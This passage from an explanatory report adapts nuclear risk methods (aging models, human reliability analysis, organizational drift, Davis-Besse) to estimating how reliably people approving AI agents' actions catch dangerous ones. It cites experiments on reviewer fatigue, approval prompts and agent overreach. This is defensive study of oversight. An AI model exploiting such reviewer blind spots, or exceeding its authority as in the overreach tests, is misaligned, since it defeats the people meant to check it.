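Vrbanic and colleagues asked readers to treat their figures as an indication only. The chief weakness was the lack of plant data on failures and degradation, and they thought nobody could accurately project risk far into the future. They cited a European study of one type of accident at a pressurized water reactor, in which aging raised that accident's contribution to core damage frequency by nearly 50 percent at 20 years and tenfold at 40. They added that some analysts advise against extending aging rates beyond about three years, citing Wolford and colleagues as an example. The limit exists because human actions are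 unpredictable unless someone has planned and modeled them. Even if an analyst knew exactly how fast a pump wears, the forecast would still depend on when people overhaul it and how well they do the job.

### Ranking components and regulating plants

A poor forecast can still be useful if it ranks components in the right order. Beckjord thought the NRC's method was most effective when used for ranking, because a few components usually accounted for most of the added risk and a plant could concentrate its maintenance on them. In 1991 an NRC regional office invited a presentation of the results for its inspectors and staff.

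Rankings are less sensitive to bad data than forecasts, but they can still be wrong. If every assumed aging rate is too high by the same factor, the order of individual components stays the same, but the order can change if the list includes pairs of components that wear together. In Beckjord's example of a boiling water reactor, the largest single contributor added 28 core damage events per million reactor-years and the largest pair, the two service water valves described earlier, added 110. If the true aging rates were a fifth of the assumed ones, the single contributor would add about 6. The pair would add only about 4, because its contribution falls with the square of the rate, so it would rank below the single contributor. Errors that differ between components can distort rankings more, as the Canadian result for cables suggests.

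The NRC also used aging PSA in the regulatory analysis for its rule on renewing reactor licenses, where numbers that experts had produced for one purpose ended up supporting a different decision. According to memoranda attached to Beckjord's letter, the draft analysis took its risk figures from a study that ranked components for research, the same 1988 work that later supplied data for the Canadian study. NRC staff agreed that a new calculation would be "more defensible", and one division asked another to supply it by the end of June 1989.

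Beckjord wrote in 1992 that the role of aging analysis in regulation was unresolved and that its procedures still needed validation. More than 20 years later, Vrbanic and colleagues found few publications and no commonly accepted approach, and described the work as coming from relatively isolated organizations. Calley and Knudsen wrote in their 2016 course notes that analysts do not typically use rising failure rates. On this evidence, aging PSA was still a research method in the mid-2010s, with some use for setting priorities, and regulators did not routinely rely on its forecasts. Practice may have changed since.

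### Modeling the pipe instead of its failure rate

Analysts can get around poor failure records by modeling the physical damage directly. Smith, Shah and colleagues (2001) tried this in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Incorporating Aging Effects into Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a feasibility study of flow-accelerated corrosion at the Surry plant in Virginia.

In December 1986, an elbow in an 18-inch pipe at Surry burst and released steam and hot water into the turbine building, killing four workers. The pipe was carbon steel, which normally has a thin layer of iron oxide on its inner surface that limits corrosion. Fast-moving water can dissolve this layer. New oxide forms from the metal beneath, the water dissolves that too, and the wall gets thinner. The elbow's wall was originally 12.7 millimeters thick, and after 13.6 years it was about 1.2 millimeters thick where it failed.

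Smith and colleagues used a load–capacity model, and their calculation has five steps.

1. A formula that Kastner and Riedle published in 1986 gives the corrosion rate. Its inputs include the speed, temperature, acidity and oxygen content of the water, the chromium and molybdenum in the steel, and the shape of the pipe.
2. The analyst multiplies this rate by an uncertain correction factor, E, to allow for errors in the formula.
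3. The corrected rate and the hours of operation give the thickness lost. The remaining thickness, the strength of the steel and the radius of the pipe give the pressure at which it would burst, which is its capacity.
4. The load is the normal operating pressure plus occasional pressure surges, which arrive at random.
5. A computer draws values for the uncertain inputs and a date for the next surge, and checks whether the surge exceeds the capacity on that date. If the pipe survives, the computer moves on to the next surge until the period ends. The share of thousands of such trials in which the pipe bursts is its failure probability. A separate calculation does the same for normal pressure.

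The correction factor came from 1,049 comparisons of calculated corrosion rates with rates measured in laboratories and power stations. When the formula gives 25 micrograms per square centimeter per hour, the true rate has a median of about 8 and a 90 percent chance of lying between about 1 and 52. The formula usually overstates corrosion, so it tends to err on the side of caution.

Smith and colleagues also tested the formula on two pipes that had burst. For the Surry elbow, it predicted an average wall loss of 16 millimeters, more than the original thickness of the wall, when the measured loss was 11.4. For a pipe that burst at the Trojan plant in Oregon in 1985, it predicted 1.7 millimeters when the measured loss was 5.8. Applying the average correction brought the Surry result to within 20 percent of the measured value but lowered the Trojan result to about a sixth of the measured value.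 They suspected that they had used the wrong value for the shape of the Trojan pipe. Physical models also depend on data, and one wrong input can make a prediction unsafely low.

### Why a fitted failure rate is incomplete

A simplified version of the Surry calculation shows why a failure rate describes this kind of damage poorly. Leaving out a correction for how far the steel stretches, the bursting pressure is roughly

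strength of the steel × remaining wall thickness ÷ radius.

With the study's values for strength (61,000 pounds per square inch), wall thickness (12.7 millimeters) and radius (229 millimeters), the new pipe bursts at about 3,400 pounds per square inch. Normal pressure is 370, and the surge that broke the pipe reached about 440. A wall thinner than about 1.65 millimeters can't withstand a surge of that size, and one thinner than about 1.4 can't withstand normal pressure.

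Suppose the wall loses 0.8 millimeters a year, close to the average at Surry, and the analyst knows this rate exactly. For 13.8 years neither pressure can break the pipe, so its failure rate is zero. For about the next four months any surge to 440 will burst it, so the failure rate equals the frequency of surges. After that the pipe bursts under normal pressure, and the failure rate has no useful meaning because failure is certain. A straight line through the origin does not fit this pattern.

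In reality the analyst doesn't know the corrosion rate, and Smith and colleagues distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is about chance events, such as the date of the next surge. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how thick the wall is now. Failures caused by surges involve chance, so they have a failure rate, which in the Surry calculation rose roughly linearly, by about 0.003 per year each year. Failures under normal pressure involve only lack of knowledge. Smith and colleagues called a fitted failure rate "incomplete" because a linear model would include only the surge failures.

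An analyst could still plot the probability of failure under normal pressure against time and derive a rate from the curve. Smith and colleagues thought this inappropriate, and one practical reason to agree is that the curve reflects what the analyst knows. A single measurement of the wall could push the supposed rate almost to zero or show that the pipe is about to burst, but it would not change how often surges occur.

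Corrosion in this pipe had a small effect on the plant's calculated risk. The pipe had about a 30 percent chance of failing in ten years, which raised the expected number of losses of main feedwater, the normal water supply to the steam generators, by about 20 percent. But these events contributed less than 1 percent of Surry's core damage frequency, so the corrosion added less than 0.2 percent to the total over ten years. A second case, which assumed a hypothetical type of steam generator at Surry, produced a similar result. Core damage frequency is also a narrow measure, since the 1986 rupture killed four people without damaging the core.

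This kind of analysis takes a lot of work. In the study's foreword, Mark Cunningham of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended reserving it for the components and aging mechanisms that contribute most to the change in risk, and using simpler methods for the rest. He suggested that for some components it might be better to rely on inspection than on a detailed model.

### From age to condition

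A load–capacity model depends on the state of the component, so it fits well with condition-based PRA. There, the analyst sets a component's failure probability from measurements of its present condition, such as a pipe's wall thickness or a pump's recent vibration, and revises it after each new measurement. The analyst uses age only as a rough guide to condition when nobody has measured it.

Vrbanic and colleagues advised analysts to use recent plant records, such as failed tests and inspection findings, to predict risk in the short term, and to avoid long-term predictions. Such records might also show that a component's failure rate is steady or falling. They suggested that the Canadian regulator start a pilot program to monitor a sample of important components, which would supply the data their study had lacked.

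The value of this approach depends on the quality of the inspections. Smith and colleagues did not count the benefit of inspection in their calculations, because they would have had to estimate how often inspectors miss a thin wall or fail to act on it. They knew only that this sometimes happened, since American plants had inspected for this kind of corrosion for several years and were still reporting failures. Like human review of AI, inspection is a barrier that sometimes misses problems, and someone has to measure how often.

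## How has the decline of people and organizations been put into risk models?

Nuclear analysts estimated how often people make errors long before they modeled aging pumps. Human reliability analysis (HRA), the part of PRA that estimates the probability of human errors, began at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s with studies of aircraft weapons systems. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a task when it comes up. For someone who approves an AI system's actions, that is the miss probability q.

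Human reliability analysis (HRA) has no equivalent of the aging acceleration a. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC, conclude that people don't follow the bathtub curve. They point out that people, unlike machines, have bad days, and that a person's reliability varies within a single day because people start slowly and are tired by the end. So HRA analysts describe the conditions at the moment of the task. A decline over months enters the estimate only if someone updates that description.

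### A base value and its multipliers

Most HRA methods start from a base probability for a type of task and adjust it for the circumstances. The simplest to follow is SPAR-H, which the NRC uses for assessing events at plants. The base value is 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as deciding whether to start a pump, and 0.001 for an action, such as starting it. The analyst then rates eight factors, including available time, stress, training and fitness for duty, and multiplies the base value by a number for each. Some of the multipliers for a diagnosis are:

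| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| About two-thirds of the time the task normally needs | 10 |
| More than twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
| Fatigue that degrades performance | 5 |
| Little experience or training | 10 |
| Much experience or training | 0.5 |
| Incomplete procedures | 20 |

Suppose an analyst treats a reviewer's judgment of an AI agent's proposal as a diagnosis, with a base value of 0.01. Cutting the reviewer's time by a third raises it to 0.1, and high stress raises that to 0.2. If the reviewer is also poorly trained, the product is 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with several bad conditions. With N as the base value and M as the product of the multipliers, here 200, the corrected value is

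N × M ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1) = 2 ÷ 2.99 = 0.67.

These jumps are far larger than any in the equipment models. A pump whose failure rate rises by 10 percent of its starting value each year needs 90 years without maintenance to reach ten times that value. In SPAR-H, a tighter schedule causes a tenfold increase immediately, and a looser one reverses it. If the multipliers are roughly right, workload could matter much more than a slow decline in a reviewer's abilities.

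The evidence behind SPAR-H's human error probabilities is thin. They come from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and others developed at Sandia. According to Kelly and Boring, THERP's numbers came from control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert estimates. Kelly and Boring still think THERP "validates as well or better than any other technique", but they warn that regulators are tempted to push human error probabilities below what is realistic. On average, people make about one error in 100 to 1,000 attempts, a much higher failure rate than that of typical hardware.

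The NRC's newer method is IDHEAS-ECA, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe. The NRC has begun to apply it and has explored using it in place of SPAR-H. It divides a task into five kinds of mental work: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. Each has its own error probability. A separate term covers the chance that the person simply runs out of time, which the analyst finds by comparing the spread of times people need with the time they have. Mental fatigue, stress, training and other factors carry weights, and the method adds their effects instead of multiplying them:

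error probability = base × (1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …)

If we apply this rule to the weights from the SPAR-H example (10, 2 and 10), just to compare the arithmetic, the base value rises by a factor of 20, to 0.2. Plain multiplication raised it by a factor of 200. Neither rule is obviously correct, because bad conditions might compound or might overlap. The NRC funded the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for the formula that IDHEAS-ECA uses.

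### One checker, and then another

For human oversight the most useful part of THERP concerns people who check other people's work. Swain and Henry Guttmann completed the full method in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which sets out models and estimated error probabilities for plant tasks. One table gives the probability that a checker fails to notice someone else's error:

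| How the checker works | Probability of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Takes an active part, for example by making a measurement | 0.01 |
| Does a special one-time check, with something to put them on alert | 0.05 |
| Does a routine check with written materials | 0.1 |
| Does a routine check without written materials | 0.2 |

Each value has an error factor of 5, so the plausible range runs from one-fifth of the value to five times the value. The values are for checks of things like valve positions and written tags, and they are not based on reviews of AI output.

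Suppose a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 100 jobs, and a checker with a written list misses one such error in ten. The valve then stays wrong after one job in 1,000. If both are experienced people doing step-by-step work under a heavy task load, the analyst multiplies each error rate by a stress factor of 2. The technician now errs in 2 jobs out of 100 and the checker misses 2 errors in 10, so the valve stays wrong after 4 jobs in 1,000. The heavier workload makes the failure four times as likely because it weakens both barriers at once.

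The checker table also suggests what decline might look like in this kind of model. A checker might at first repeat each measurement, after some months rely on the written list, and finally go by memory. The miss probability would rise in steps from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 0.2, even though the checker's skills stayed the same. An analyst who asked only about training and experience would not see these changes. Somebody would have to watch how the checker works.

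A second checker helps less than independence would imply. THERP defines five levels of dependence between two people's errors, from zero to complete. If N is the probability that the second person errs when working independently, the probability given that the first person has already erred is N, (1 + 19N)/20, (1 + 6N)/7, (1 + N)/2 or 1. With N = 0.1 for both checkers, out of 1,000 errors that reach them:

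| Dependence | Second checker's miss probability after the first has missed | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.10 | 10 |
| Low | 0.145 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 23 |
| High | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 |

Under high dependence, the second checker cuts the misses from 100 to 55, whereas an independent checker would cut them to 10. THERP's checker table lists a similar miss probability, 0.5, for a second checker on a routine task and gives no credit for any further checkers.

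To choose a THERP dependence level, analysts ask whether the two people work closely together, at the same time and place, and whether one defers to the other. According to Kelly and Boring, stress counts as dependence if it changes how one person's behavior relates to the other's, for example if operators under stress start leaving decisions to the shift supervisor. Stress that only raises both people's error rates does not count. Two reviewers who both read an AI system's confident summary before reading its proposal might be dependent in a similar way, though THERP's levels weren't designed for such a case.

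### What happened when real crews were tested

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, reports a test of these estimates at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a full-scale control room simulator. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents, and 13 teams of analysts used different HRA methods to predict how often crews would fail at particular actions. The analysts made their predictions without seeing the crews' results, and the staff who scored the crews did not see the predictions.

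The accidents had easy and hard versions. In one accident, a tube bursts inside a steam generator, and the crew must identify and isolate that generator. In the hard version, the radiation readings that would normally show which generator it is also fail, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the action as required.

Even after removing the highest and lowest estimates for each action, predictions for the same action differed by about a factor of 10 in the loss-of-feedwater accidents and up to about 100 in the tube-rupture accidents. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, which undercuts the common regulatory practice of treating some methods as safe upper limits. Many estimates for the hardest actions were too low. One team, using a simplified version of THERP, assumed that crews would diagnose the tube rupture correctly once they had opened the right procedure, and gave an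 error probability of 0.025 to an action that every crew failed.

With so few crews, the study could show that estimates for hard tasks were too optimistic, but it couldn't show whether 0.001 or 0.01 was the better figure for an easy one. If none of 14 crews fails, the true error probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. The analysts as a group did better at ranking. In the tube-rupture accidents, the group's estimates put the four hardest actions in the right order, though individual analyses often got the order wrong.

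It is also unclear how much of the disagreement came from the methods themselves. Most methods were applied by only one team, so the NRC study could not cleanly separate a method's weaknesses from those of the team using it. A later conference paper, *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, attributes much of the disagreement to the analysts' knowledge and experience, which affected the results because the methods lacked clear guidance.

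Crews varied more than the analysts had assumed, even with detailed emergency procedures. In a hard version of the feedwater accident, two of the three steam generator level readings were faulty. The crews had the trends on display but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring feedwater that they did not question the levels. A person who reviews an AI's proposals by working carefully down a checklist could miss an unsafe one for the same reason.

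The Halden results also bear on dependence between failures. When steam generators lose their water supply, crews can cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", releasing coolant through relief valves while pumping in more. In the hard version of this scenario, 7 of 10 crews failed to start bleed and feed before the steam generators dried out, but all 7 then started it in time to prevent core damage. Most analysts had used THERP's dependence rules, under which an early failure makes a later one more likely, and their estimates were too pessimistic.

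Seven successes are not much evidence, but they rule out the stronger levels of dependence. If the chance of a second failure had been at least 0.5, as high dependence implies, seven straight successes would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Under moderate dependence, where the chance is at least one in seven, they would happen up to a third of the time. The crews probably recovered because conditions changed and gave them new information. A second reviewer who sees the same screen as the first gets no new information, so the Halden result is weak grounds for optimism about double approval.

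Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that human reliability analysis (HRA) carries over easily to people who work with AI. An analyst could fit an AI system into an existing category such as complexity, training or interface quality, but nobody set the multipliers with AI in mind. The AI system may also change, which would quickly make the analysis outdated. Their hardest case is a person who is officially in control but gradually becomes unable to intervene as trust grows and understanding fades. They consider this slow drift difficult to quantify because most HRA estimates describe one moment, and they suggest simulation-based methods instead. Their paper draws on professional experience and interviews and does not measure drift.

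### From management to a failure probability

Poor conditions for reviewers usually have causes higher up in the organization. Kelly and Boring report that of 40 teams the NRC sent to investigate serious events, 83 percent cited management and organization as a factor, more than any other category. Only 10 percent cited workload. In a separate set of 37 events, failure to correct known deficiencies appeared 15 times as a latent error, one that goes unnoticed until something else goes wrong. These counts show how often investigators blame management after an accident, but not how much poor management raises the probability of one, because nobody did the same count at plants that had no accident.

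Several groups tried to supply that missing link in the 1990s and 2000s. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Dean Murphy proposed the simplest structure in 1996, under the name SAM, for system, actions and management. The analyst starts with an ordinary PRA, identifies the human decisions and actions that change its probabilities, and then estimates how management affects the likelihood of each action. For a failure F, possible actions A and a management policy M,

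P(F given M) = sum over all actions of P(F given A) × P(A given M).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer misses a danger 5 percent of the time when reading a whole proposal and 40 percent of the time when skimming. If management allows five minutes per proposal, 90 percent of proposals get a full reading, and the overall chance of missing a danger, q, is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.085. If management allows one minute, 40 percent get a full reading and q rises to 0.26, even though the reviewer's skill at each kind of reading has not changed.

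In an earlier study, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck traced risk back this way for the heat-resistant tiles on the space shuttle. They estimated that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for about 85 percent of the risk, then looked at what weakened the work on the tiles, including time pressure and turnover among technicians. NASA could act on such findings without trusting the exact probabilities.

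The Norwegian offshore industry took a more standardized route. In 2006 Terje Aven, Snorre Sklet and Jan Erik Vinnem published BORA, a method for analyzing leaks of oil and gas on production platforms. One of its scenarios is a valve left in the wrong position after maintenance, where the barriers are a check of the work and a leak test. The analyst begins with the industry average probability that a barrier fails, P_ave, and asks experts for a lowest and highest plausible value. The analyst then picks the factors that influence the barrier, grades each from A (best practice) through C (industry average) to F (worst), and weights them so that the weights add up to 1. The adjusted probability is

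P = P_ave × (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …)

where Q is P_low/P_ave for an A, 1 for a C and P_high/P_ave for an F, with the other grades spaced evenly between these.

For example, a person who approves AI actions might have an average miss probability of 0.1, with a lowest value of 0.02 and a highest of 0.5 (these values are invented).

| Factor | Weight | Grade | Q | Weight × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.4 | E | 3.67 | 1.47 |
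| Competence | 0.3 | C | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Design of the approval screen | 0.2 | B | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Supervision | 0.1 | D | 2.33 | 0.23 |

The sum is 2.12, so the miss probability is about 0.21. BORA's result always stays within the range the experts set, which avoids the impossible values that SPAR-H has to correct. But one very bad factor cannot raise the result much on its own. With the other three factors at C, the worst possible workload raises q only to 0.26, even if in reality an approver with no time approves everything.

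Both SAM and BORA mainly adjust one barrier at a time. Keyvan Davoudian, Jya-Syin Wu and George Apostolakis addressed the connections between barriers in their 1994 Work Process Analysis Model (WPAM). They followed a routine job, such as corrective maintenance, from planning and scheduling to execution and paperwork. Experts rated organizational factors at each stage, such as time urgency and coordination of work. The analyst then searched the accident sequences in the plant's PRA for failures linked to the same work process. For example, one careless planning group might prepare the work on two valves, each with a 0.01 chance of being left shut. If the second valve's probability rises to 0.2 whenever the first is shut, the chance that both are shut is 0.002, twenty times the 0.0001 expected if the failures were independent.

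These methods track change over time only if someone enters new scores. SoTeRiA, which Zahra Mohaghegh and Ali Mosleh published in 2009, was meant to track it without them. It combines a simulation of how an organization changes, a network of probabilities linking factors such as training and commitment to people's performance, and the fault trees and accident sequences of an ordinary risk model. Mohaghegh and Mosleh used airline maintenance as their example. SoTeRiA's structure is close to what a model of declining oversight would need, because management decisions change the failure probabilities from month to month.

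None of these became a routine part of nuclear PRA, apparently for several reasons. Their key inputs, the weights and conditional probabilities, come mostly from expert judgment, and there are too few accidents to check them against. The Halden results suggest how unreliable that judgment can be even for a single well-defined control-room action, before management is considered. The failure data in a PRA already reflect both good and bad management, so adding a management factor risks counting its effect twice, as with maintenance in aging models. Regulators could also inspect management practices instead of modeling them. SPAR-H does include a related "work processes" factor, but for a diagnosis it changes the error probability by at most a factor of two.

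### Drift toward the boundary

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed an explanation for why organizations weaken their own barriers without deciding to. He described everyday work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload, and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push it away from unacceptable workload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pushes move work toward the accident boundary. Safety campaigns push back, but people feel the costs and effort every day and see the accident boundary only when someone crosses it.

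Rasmussen added that many barriers can make this worse. When one person skips a check, another barrier usually catches the error, so the shortcut looks safe. How close that person is to an accident then depends on other people's shortcuts, which that person can't see.

The space shuttle *Challenger* fits his account. In an article that Kelly and Boring reprint for their students, Sharon Beder describes research by William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, who found that managers at NASA and its contractor grew more confident with each successful launch and cut back on tests and inspections. Rubber seals in the booster rockets showed damage after three of the five flights in 1984 and eight of the nine in 1985, but the managers came to accept this as normal because the shuttle kept returning. *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. Beder also quotes the engineer Henry Petroski,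 who thought engineers raise safety margins after accidents and lower them when none occur, which could make structural failures come in cycles.

Rasmussen's picture has no numbers in it. To get some, researchers have used system dynamics, in which quantities such as backlog or commitment to safety rise and fall at rates that depend on one another. A toy version with one equation shows the mechanism. Let S be the share of required checks that people really carry out. Production pressure removes a fraction p of them each year. Skipped checks cause incidents, and incidents prompt managers to restore some of what is missing:

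dS/dt = −pS + k(1 − S)²

The squared term appears because the number of incidents and the amount left to restore both grow with the share of skipped checks. When everyone does every check, S = 1 and the restoring term is zero, so S always starts to fall. With p = 0.2 and k = 0.8 per year, it settles at about 0.61. Doubling the pressure p lowers that to 0.5, as does halving k, which could happen just because staff stop reporting incidents. These numbers are invented, but the equation shows how doing the checks well can remove the incidents that prompt people to keep doing them.

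David Cooke (2003) modeled the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, where an explosion killed 26 miners in May 1992. In his model, managers who miss production targets push for output at the expense of safety, unsafe conditions cause incidents, and the lost time puts the mine further behind. Nancy Leveson's group at MIT modeled NASA's safety organization after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, to see whether a new independent technical authority would last. The authority stayed effective in some simulation runs, but in others it succeeded at first, then attention declined and risk rose rapidly. The number of safety waivers, an obvious warning sign to watch, climbed only after risk had begun to rise.

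Such models can help analysts compare policies or find which warning signs come early. They are weaker than aging PSA for forecasting because few of their rates come from measurement. Cooke was also explaining an accident whose outcome he knew, and a model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce almost any history. Neither model yields a failure probability that an analyst could put directly into an event tree.

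### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a clear nuclear example of a weakening human barrier. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than 15 centimeters of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, less than a centimeter thick, held back the reactor's pressure.

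As a barrier against this, workers were supposed to clean boric acid off the lid and inspect the metal during refueling outages, about every two years. At the outages before 2002 they left some of the deposits in place, so nobody could see the metal underneath. Access was awkward, and the owner had repeatedly postponed a modification to make it easier. Another sign was rust from the corrosion, which clogged the filters of radiation monitors. Staff responded by changing the filters more often, eventually about every other day.

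Oversight by the regulator, the NRC, weakened as well. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the plants most susceptible to cracking to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for its next refueling outage. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down but agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the staff had agreed largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

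The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition in the year before the shutdown had raised the probability of core damage by about 0.006, or one in 170, which is some 60 times the agency's annual goal. The estimate includes the effects of other faults, such as debris that might have blocked the emergency cooling system, and depends on uncertain judgments about when the lining would have burst.

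Before the corrosion was discovered, an analyst applying the aging formulas would have based the exposure time on the two years between inspections, and the records would have supported this because the outages took place on schedule. But inspectors could not see the metal beneath the deposits they left in place, so the true exposure time had been growing since the corrosion began, several years before anyone looked at the bare steel.

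## How does a reviewer's reliability change with workload and with trust in the AI?

A person who approves an AI agent's actions can become less reliable, as the Davis-Besse inspections did, while still logging every approval on time. At least two processes can cause this. Fatigue builds up over a working session, and rest relieves most of it. Trust grows as the AI keeps getting things right, and rest does little to reduce it, because a reviewer who has watched an agent succeed several hundred times still remembers that the next day.

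A night off relieves most of a reviewer's fatigue but barely changes their trust in the AI, so in the aging models its age improvement factor ρ is near 1 for fatigue and near 0 for trust. Fatigue depends on how many proposals the reviewer has judged since the last break, while trust depends on how long the AI has gone without a visible mistake. An analyst who combined the two into a single yearly increase in the reviewer's error rate could recommend shorter shifts for someone who is well rested but no longer expects to find mistakes.

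### Fatigue within a session

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied fatigue of this kind in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. His participants watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and a little over a quarter in each later half hour, so most of the decline came early. Half-hour rests between half-hour spells largely prevented it. This pattern may not apply to reviewing an AI's work, because watching a dial is very different from judging whether a command will delete the wrong folder.

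For the approval of AI actions, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, wrote down an explicit fatigue curve and simulated its consequences. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review number C, the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability r falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches a floor of 0.2:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C)) when ℓ is greater than C

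Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C = 50, the reviewer's reliability r is 1 through the 50th review, then falls to 0.8 at the 60th, 0.5 at the 75th, and 0.2 from the 90th onward. The miss probability q is 1 − r, so by the 90th review the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous actions.

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions of coding agents, which he had labeled by hand: 42 safe, 52 that needed a person's approval and 31 that a guard should block. A guard program gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and an AI model for the rest. It let low-scoring actions through and escalated the others to the reviewer. A dangerous action (one that needed approval or should be blocked) could get through if the guard scored it too low or if the tired reviewer approved it.

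When the guard escalates more actions, it misses fewer dangerous ones, but the reviewer misses more. Suppose the 60th action of the day is dangerous. If the guard escalates everything, this action is the reviewer's 60th review, when the reviewer's reliability is 0.8. If the guard let a third of the earlier actions through, it is about the 40th review, and the reviewer catches it, provided the guard escalates it. Turan tried every threshold for three values of C.

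| Reviewer's capacity C | Share of actions escalated at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating 64 to 72 percent of actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and he states that the best setting is below full escalation as a direct result of this assumption. No people took part, and he measured how far reviewers disagree about which actions are risky by using three AI personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance).

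The percentages in the table also depend on the test set, in which 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous. Dangerous actions are far rarer in ordinary work, so the best escalation rate would probably be lower. The formula has no term for rest, so an organization using it would have to decide whether ℓ resets to zero after a short break or only overnight.

AI assistance can add to a reviewer's workload. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers had a higher workload when they read code with an AI assistant than without one, regardless of code size or experience. The paper's explanation is that they also had to manage the exchange with the assistant and compare its answers with their own understanding. The experiment supports a link between AI use and effort, but an analyst would still need to know how many more errors reviewers miss under a higher workload.

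### What paid testers missed

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closest to measuring Turan's curve. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and did not tell them which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

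Only 143 testers refused, so the miss probability was 0.86. Early in a session testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5 percent. Even the fresh testers did worse than Turan's exhausted reviewer, who still catches 20 percent. Their miss probability was at least four times the 0.1 to 0.2 that THERP gives for routine checks. The decline over the session looks small when measured as a miss probability, which rose from 0.83 to 0.95, because testers already missed about five in six dangerous commands at the start.

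These figures may not apply to working developers. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. Those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

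The experiment also can't separate fatigue from trust. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester is more tired and has also learned to expect harmless prompts. Giving some testers a break just before the dangerous command could distinguish the two. Fatigue would be the cause if their catch rate recovered, and trust would be the cause if it stayed at 5 percent.

The earlier example of an automated filter followed by a human approver assumed that the two miss commands independently, and Anthropic's counts can be used to check this. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands. Testers caught 6 of those 116, or 5 percent, but they caught 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked, or 15 percent. If the misses had been independent, a tester placed after the classifier would have reduced the 116 misses to about 100. On these counts, the tester would have reduced them only to 110. Nobody ran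 the two in series, so these figures are calculated from separate decisions, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize.

Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), gives a lower miss probability. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which overreached, meaning that the agent went beyond its authority. People who judged every action themselves approved 40 percent of the overreaching ones. Others first wrote rules that allowed, blocked or referred certain actions, and they approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that still reached them. Because the rules changed which actions people saw, the comparison does not show that writing rules made anyone less careful.

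### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. Psychologists use a related term, complacency, for monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable. The paper quotes Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past his exits while "immersed in emails or calls".

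In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simplified flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some with only their instruments. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded to 97 percent of those events. When the aid's instructions contradicted the instruments, students followed the aid about 65 percent of the time, even though they had been told that the instruments were always correct.

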